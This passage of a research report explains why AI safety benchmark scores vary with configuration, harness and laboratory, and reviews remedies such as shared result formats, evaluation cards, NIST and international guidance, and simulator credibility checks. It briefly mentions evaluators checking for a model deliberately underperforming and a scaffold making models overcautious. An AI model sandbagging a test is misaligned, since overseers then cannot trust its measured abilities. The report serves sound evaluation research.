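The benchmark's 15.1% largely reflects differences in difficulty, such as an average of 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on the sycophancy items with direct prompting. These differences don't affect a ranking if every model takes the same benchmarks. Rankings change when different models do well on different benchmarks, and this interaction between model and benchmark accounts for another 1.9%.

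Li and colleagues found much larger shares, partly because they divided up the variation in whole scores rather than in individual responses. When the text route was used, the template, decoding and solved examples together accounted for 22% to 35% of the variation on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, while the model accounted for 2% to 9%. On TruthfulQA, those settings accounted for 19% and the model for 25%. Interactions, where a setting affected the models differently or its effect depended on other settings, accounted for 41% to 54% on all four benchmarks.

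### Fixing one configuration

The simplest way to rank systems or apply a pass mark despite the variation is to test every system in the same configuration. This gives a regulator comparable scores and prevents developers from choosing the most flattering settings. But developers can tune their models to the official configuration, and a model that passes there may fail elsewhere. A fixed configuration also works well for a developer tracking changes between versions of its own model. A buyer benefits most if it can test with the system prompt and scaffold it will use, because it doesn't need a ranking that holds in other companies' products.

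A regulator who wants a pass to provide more assurance can add a safety margin, which measurement specialists call a guard band. ISO/IEC (2012) distinguishes consumer's risk, the risk of accepting something that should fail, from producer's risk, the risk of rejecting something that should pass. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (UKAS, 2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, explains why a pass mark can't be a valid decision rule on its own.

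Suppose a regulator wants systems to average more than 70% over all acceptable configurations, and scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 10 points. For the table, suppose also that the regulator picks configurations at random and that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Test | Score needed to pass | System with a true average of 70% passes | System with a true average of 80% fails |
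|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration, no margin | 70% | 50% | 16% |
| One configuration, with margin | 86% | 5% | 74% |
| Average of ten configurations, with margin | 75% | 5% | 6% |

When systems are tested in only one configuration, the margin protects the public but also rejects most of the good systems. Averaging scores across ten configurations makes it rare to pass a bad system or reject a good one, but requires ten times as much testing. The average still hides a configuration in which the system is dangerous.

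### Reporting the worst case or the range

For serious harms, a regulator may prefer to judge a system by its worst result, which protects people when attackers or careless users can choose the configuration. This can be too strict when a configuration is faulty or unrealistic. On XSTest, each of the three small models had a lowest score of 50.5%, so a worst-case rule with a 70% pass mark would fail them all without showing which is safest. Evaluators need to read the raw outputs before they blame the model for such a score.

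Like a range, the worst result depends on how many configurations an evaluator tries, so judging by it favors developers who test few. A regulator who uses this rule has to set the list of configurations in advance. A buyer can ignore a failure in a scaffold it will never use, provided outsiders can't recreate the same conditions.

A range of scores gives more information than a single score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests averaging over questions, equivalent wordings and reruns, but reporting how the result changes with temperature or scoring method. If a setting is held fixed, such as when every test uses the same prompt template, averaging doesn't remove its effect.

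Ranges are probably most useful to developers, who can investigate the configurations with the lowest scores. If the individual scores are reported too, a buyer can see whether a model's advantage over a competitor depends on one setting. A regulator needs an extra rule, because a range can include the pass mark, as Qwen's XSTest range of 50.5% to 92.6% would if the mark were 70%. One option is to pass a system if its whole range is above the mark, fail it if the whole range is below, and require more testing otherwise.

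### Testing for equivalence

Sometimes people only need to know whether a change makes a meaningful difference. A developer may want to replace a scaffold, a buyer may wonder if a cheaper model is as safe, and a regulator may need to decide whether an updated system requires a full new assessment. An ordinary significance test isn't enough to tell, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

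An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than the largest one that would be acceptable. Gringras set that limit at 2 percentage points and counted two set-ups as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay between −2 and +2. The interval for ReAct was −1.19 to −0.30, so it passed. ReAct's effect was also statistically significant, so it was probably real but too small to matter by his standard.

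Averages can also mislead here. The critic scaffold's combined score passed despite a 7.6-point drop on BBQ. Only four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct prompting on a single benchmark showed equivalence. A regulator who allowed updates based on the combined score could miss a large loss on one kind of safety.

The margin also needs to suit the risk. A drop from 70% to 68% may be tolerable, but a drop from 98% to 96% doubles the number of failures. Small margins also require a lot of data. If two set-ups both have a true safety rate of 90%, an evaluator needs about 3,900 independent responses from each for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points. Running the same items in both set-ups can reduce that number. It also shows whether the same items fail, which matters because two set-ups can have equal totals but different failures, as the two driving simulators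 did.

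## What standards would make safety scores comparable?

No current standard makes safety scores comparable on its own. New formats let evaluators record how they produced a score, but most published results still leave out basic settings. Even a complete record only shows why two scores differ. A common configuration would remove many of the differences, but it can keep some models from performing their best, and it gives developers a reason to tune their models to the test. Simulated driving tests also need evidence that the simulator predicts what a real car does.

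The three evaluation packages that scored one model between 46% and 68% on TruthfulQA show how these remedies differ. If each laboratory disclosed its package, a careful reader could work out why the scores disagree. With a shared data format, software could find such mismatches among thousands of results. With a common configuration, every laboratory would report about the same score, but that score could be 46% or 68%, and separate evidence would be needed to decide which better measures truthfulness.

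### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one file format for evaluation results and a public database to hold them. Each record has four blocks, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The example in the last column is invented.

| Block | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and how | An outside laboratory, using Inspect AI |
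| Model | Which model, and whether it ran through a provider's interface or on the evaluator's own software | Model X, through a hosting company |
| Configuration | Settings for generating the output | Temperature 0, up to 512 tokens |
| Results | The score and how to interpret it | 12% attack success rate, lower is better |

The results block prevents some simple misreadings. For example, a score of 12% is fairly good as an attack success rate but terrible as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. The project's team found a similar problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Different sources had calculated it per token, per word or per byte, and these numbers aren't comparable.

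Evaluators can also attach the model's output for each prompt so others can rescore the answers. This would expose errors such as Gemma-4's misleading 100% on CTI-Bench.

The database holds about 230,000 results on some 2,200 benchmarks, many of which are variants of popular ones. Contributors can leave fields blank, and software automatically converts results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect AI. Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, so when two laboratories report different results, both stay visible. Sharing results could also save money, since the team estimates that reproducing those collected so far would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

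To test the format, the team reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard, converted the old and new scores to the same format and compared them. The results mostly matched, and the team traced the mismatches to faults in procedure. This check is useful, but it covers only one package's records, so it doesn't show how well people could reconcile scores from different packages, where the gaps of over 20 percentage points appeared.

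The format works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports tests with several agents. Missing information is a bigger problem. Model providers named the platform that served their model in only 2% of cases, even though the platform can change the model's precision, cut off its answers or ignore a setting.

### Warnings next to the score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with information about benchmarks and models, and displays warnings next to each score. Its design is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run evaluations, build AI systems or work on policy.

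Each score has a place in a five-level hierarchy: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark (a split), and the scoring rule. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can use the hierarchy to learn that the number is the accuracy the company Artificial Analysis published for the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark.

Safety scores need the same detail. Separate results for BBQ's two kinds of item show that the critic scaffold lowered the total score mostly by making the models too cautious. The lower total alone could be misread as increased prejudice.

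The cards show four signals:

| Signal | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are the settings for a rerun available? | Ignores the random seed and the hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry? | Doesn't judge the quality of the benchmark |
| Provenance | Did the developer or someone else report the score? | Relies on what the reporter states |
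| Comparability | Do scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5%? | Uses one threshold for every test and ignores chance variation |

The cards show policymakers a plain sentence, such as one saying that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model, and show researchers the list of missing settings. They don't grade anyone or set a pass mark.

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 published results. These covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% of which lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, while the developers filled in none.

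Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Where more than one party had reported, 7.2% of pairs showed a difference above the 5% threshold. Among groups of results from different organisations using the same scoring rule, 94 of 181 (51.9%) showed such a difference. Reuel and colleagues present the larger figure as a main finding, but those 181 groups are a tiny and probably unusual part of the record. Safety benchmarks do better than others on independence, with 0.8% of results coming only from the developer, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

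The reproducibility signal can miss some of the largest shifts in a score. For an ordinary benchmark, it requires only the temperature and the maximum output length. A result with both would raise no warning even if the evaluator hadn't named the package, the prompt template or the rule for extracting answers. In the TruthfulQA comparison, all three packages used greedy decoding, but their scores still differed by 22 points. For agents, the signal also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but the plan and limits were missing from every agent result in the collection.

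The 5% threshold is also a rough guide. Suppose two laboratories test the same model, whose true accuracy is 75%, and each draws its own 200 questions. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time by chance alone. With 5,000 questions each, a 4-point gap would almost certainly be real, but it would fall below the threshold. Statistical guidance that NIST published in February 2026 offers a better basis for comparing scores. It uses statistical models to estimate the uncertainty in each score, and demonstrates them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks.

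### What full disclosure leaves open

Under some proposals, evaluators would disclose more than these databases usually contain. Li and colleagues offer their GRID card as a disclosure form for research. They argue that benchmark papers often leave out choices such as the template, decoding and scoring rule, and they found in their own experiments that these choices could reverse a ranking.

OpenAI has a longer list of what outside evaluators should report when they test agents. They should state the claim their report is meant to support, what the tasks involve, the budget, and which model, tools, scaffold and safeguards they tested. They should also explain how they tried to bring out the model's ability and how they checked for problems such as refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance.

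OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an agent completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, the expected cost is $400 per success ($20 / 0.05), which an attacker may find cheap. Another evaluator who gives the same agent ten attempts per task would report a success rate of about 40%. Reporting the cost per attempt and the number of attempts would let a reader reconcile the two rates.

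A truthful and complete card can still mislead. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14% to 69% across 48 configurations. A developer could try all 48, publish the 69% and fill in every field correctly. Readers would know how to reproduce the score, but not that the developer had picked the highest one.

Preregistration, which means publishing the plan for a test before running it, helps with this problem. Evaluators can still change the plan, but readers can see that they did. For example, Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to his registered plan after he realised that the items he had first registered didn't test a safety property. Preregistration is very rare in published evaluations, and none of the benchmark records that Reuel and colleagues examined linked to a preregistered plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks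 evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, which would also reveal a search through 48 configurations.

A record of one run also doesn't show how much the score would change under other conditions. In their comment on NIST's draft guidance, researchers at Princeton University ask for reports on how results change when evaluators reword the prompts, reorder the data or deliberately cause technical faults. This testing takes more work than filling in a form, but it can show a buyer that a model's advantage may disappear in slightly different use, which a list of settings can't.

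### What governments recommend

The main US text is NIST's AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It covers choosing a benchmark to fit the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. In early December 2026, the news page of the NIST centre responsible for the draft listed newer publications but no final version.

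The centre has moved on to other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a separate draft, which the centre opened for comment in November. SI stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with something like an internet search.

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU built on the January draft in their first joint guidance. They completed it around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For comparing models, the institutes separate how a model generates its output from how the evaluator scores it. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same for some purposes, but can differ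 if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The scoring rule would remove much of the disagreement caused by using different graders. A shared judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another, so the network also recommends checking judges against human labels on a representative sample.

The guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes tests of refusals, safeguards, and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents. Many of its practices would still help, such as recording the exact version of the code, but it doesn't establish how to compare the refusal rates and attack success rates that developers often publish as safety scores.

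In the EU, the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses some of the same issues. The network notes that its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from a fault in the test. How much the reproducibility requirement helps with comparisons depends on how strictly evaluators apply it, because a score can repeat perfectly in one harness and still change by 20 points in another.

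NIST has also started a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which it does the testing itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the programme uses data only NIST holds. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary, and anyone can submit a model that works with the programme's interface and criteria. Having one tester apply one set of criteria avoids the differences between laboratories. Keeping the questions hidden also makes it harder to train a model on the answers, though a developer could still tune it to the format. The programme will have four phases, and the first accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results.

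In August, NIST (2026) also introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. It is meant to be customisable, because the right test depends on the application. A hospital and a bank could each get a better test this way, but their scores would be harder to compare.

### One harness for all, or the best one for each?

OLMES, a standard by Gu and colleagues, is an earlier attempt to standardise the settings. According to Gringras, it draws attention to choices such as prompt formatting, the information in the prompt, the correction of answer probabilities and the exact definition of the task. Agreeing on these would settle cases like the invented question about the Great Wall of China, where correcting for answer length changed which option the harness picked. Evaluators would still need to agree on which judge or scaffold to use.

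With a fixed harness, a difference in scores can't come from a difference in test code, and developers can't each choose the set-up that favours their own model. But a shared set-up can still put some models at a disadvantage. A template that works well for one model can work badly for another, and a scaffold without compaction can end a run early if the model needs a long context.

According to OpenAI, evaluators would ideally build a separate harness for each task and system, but this is currently impractical. If each system uses its own best set-up, OpenAI wants the report to label the result a comparison of whole systems.

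When a harness is tailored to a model, the choice of who tailors it can affect the score. In a test of hacking ability, a developer that wants its model to look safe has little reason to build a strong scaffold. In a test of refusals, the same developer could add a system prompt that makes the model refuse more requests of every kind. Both choices would improve the safety score without making the underlying model safer. An outside evaluator has less reason to make them, but may not know as well as the developer how to get the model to perform at its best.

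Tailoring can also overfit a harness to the questions in a test. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the items into separate sets. Evaluators explore with a few items, adjust prompts and settings on roughly 70% to 80% of the total, and calculate the reported score on the remaining 20% to 30%. On a small benchmark, this makes the score much less precise. If an evaluator reserves 50 of 200 items for the final score, the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy is nearly 6 points, compared with about 3 for the full set. The network says that the percentages are only a starting point and that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

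One way out of the dispute is for an outside evaluator to run both a shared harness and the developer's own, and publish both scores. Suppose two models take a hacking test and get these invented results:

| Tasks completed | Shared scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% |

B leads by 5 points in the shared scaffold, and A leads by 20 when each developer supplies its own. A regulator worried about misuse should pay most attention to A's 70%, because an attacker could build a similar scaffold. A researcher comparing the models in the same set-up would use the shared-scaffold scores, though B may lead there just because the scaffold suits it better.

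The 30-point gap between A's scores could mean that A can do much more than it shows with the shared scaffold, or that the developer fitted its own scaffold to this test. Running A with both scaffolds on new tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If A scores 40% with the shared scaffold and 68% with the developer's, the extra ability is probably real. If it scores 40% and 45%, most of the original gain came from fitting the scaffold to the old tasks.

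Publishing both numbers roughly doubles the cost of testing, and a company can still advertise the one it prefers. It also doesn't help if the developer's scaffold is deliberately weak. When testing for dangerous abilities, the evaluator could solve this problem by building a strong scaffold of its own and reporting the highest score from any set-up.

### Scenario files and credible simulators

Driving tests can be compared only if they use the same scenario. ASAM OpenSCENARIO is a common file format for describing what the other road users do and what triggers each action. If two simulators support it, testers have less to rebuild by hand than the researchers who moved the PeVi tests did.

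How a scenario triggers an event can affect the comparison. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 120 m from the car's starting point after 5 seconds. A car driving at 20 m/s is then 20 m away, and a car driving at 18 m/s is 30 m away, so the slower car has more room to stop. If the pedestrian instead steps out when the car is 20 m away, both cars have the same distance to stop. Both tests are reasonable, since the first rewards a cautious approach and the second isolates the reaction, but their results aren't comparable.

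A shared scenario file does not change the simulator's physics, sensor models or start-up procedure, so the same scenario can still play out differently from run to run, as the motorway scenario in CARLA did. Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure.

Regulators also need a reason to believe what a simulator shows. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles includes a credibility assessment for virtual test tools, and so does UN guidance on testing automated driving. The most direct evidence comes from running some scenarios both in simulation and on a test track. The choice of measure matters here, as an invented example with 100 scenarios shows:

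| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 4 | 4 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 6 | 86 |

The simulator agrees with the track in 90 scenarios, and the failure rates are 8% in the simulator and 10% on the track. Yet the simulator missed six of the ten track failures. It would pass a credibility rule based only on total agreement or average failure rates, but would probably fail one based on the share of track failures it found.

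When the simulator and track results disagree, the manufacturer can correct the simulator, but then it needs new track tests to check the correction. Otherwise it may have just fitted the simulator to those 100 scenarios, as an evaluator can fit a prompt to the questions in a benchmark. Track tests also need to be repeated, because a car near its limits may pass once and fail the next time. Agreement with a second simulator is weaker evidence than agreement with track tests, since both simulators can share an error.

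Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend judging each claim separately and reporting which parts of a test were real. They divide a test into six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its driving software. Labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" don't show which of these components were real. One test with that label might use the car's real computer with simulated sensor data, while another might also include real brakes.

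They also distinguish real data used to build a simulator from evidence that its results are right. A simulator that rebuilds streets from recorded drives may look very realistic, but the recordings don't show whether a car that crashes in the simulator would also crash on the real street.

### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

Some of these proposals are already in use, while others are still drafts or templates.

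| Proposal | Status by December 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Public database | Reruns mostly matched HELM's records |
| Evaluation Cards | Public website | Audit of published results; favourable interviews, with a fuller usability study planned |
| GRID card | Research template | Experiments show why its authors want more disclosure |
| OpenAI's reporting list | Recommendation | Examples from past evaluations |
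| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft | The centre's experience of testing models |
| Joint guidance from the institutes | First version complete | Experience of the member institutes |
| Component-level reports on simulators | Recommendation | Review of 235 studies |

Most of this evidence shows that a problem exists or that people can use a tool. A more direct experiment would be to give several laboratories the same model and a completed card, and give other laboratories the model with only the usual description from a paper. If the first group's scores were much closer together, the card would have made the test more reproducible.

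The closest thing to this experiment is the 2024 pilot in which three government institutes tested the same model and got different scores on school maths problems. One cause was the limit on output length, which a good disclosure card would include. The other was the rule for extracting answers, which is harder to describe in a form. The institutes found that difference only by sharing their code and reading the outputs together.
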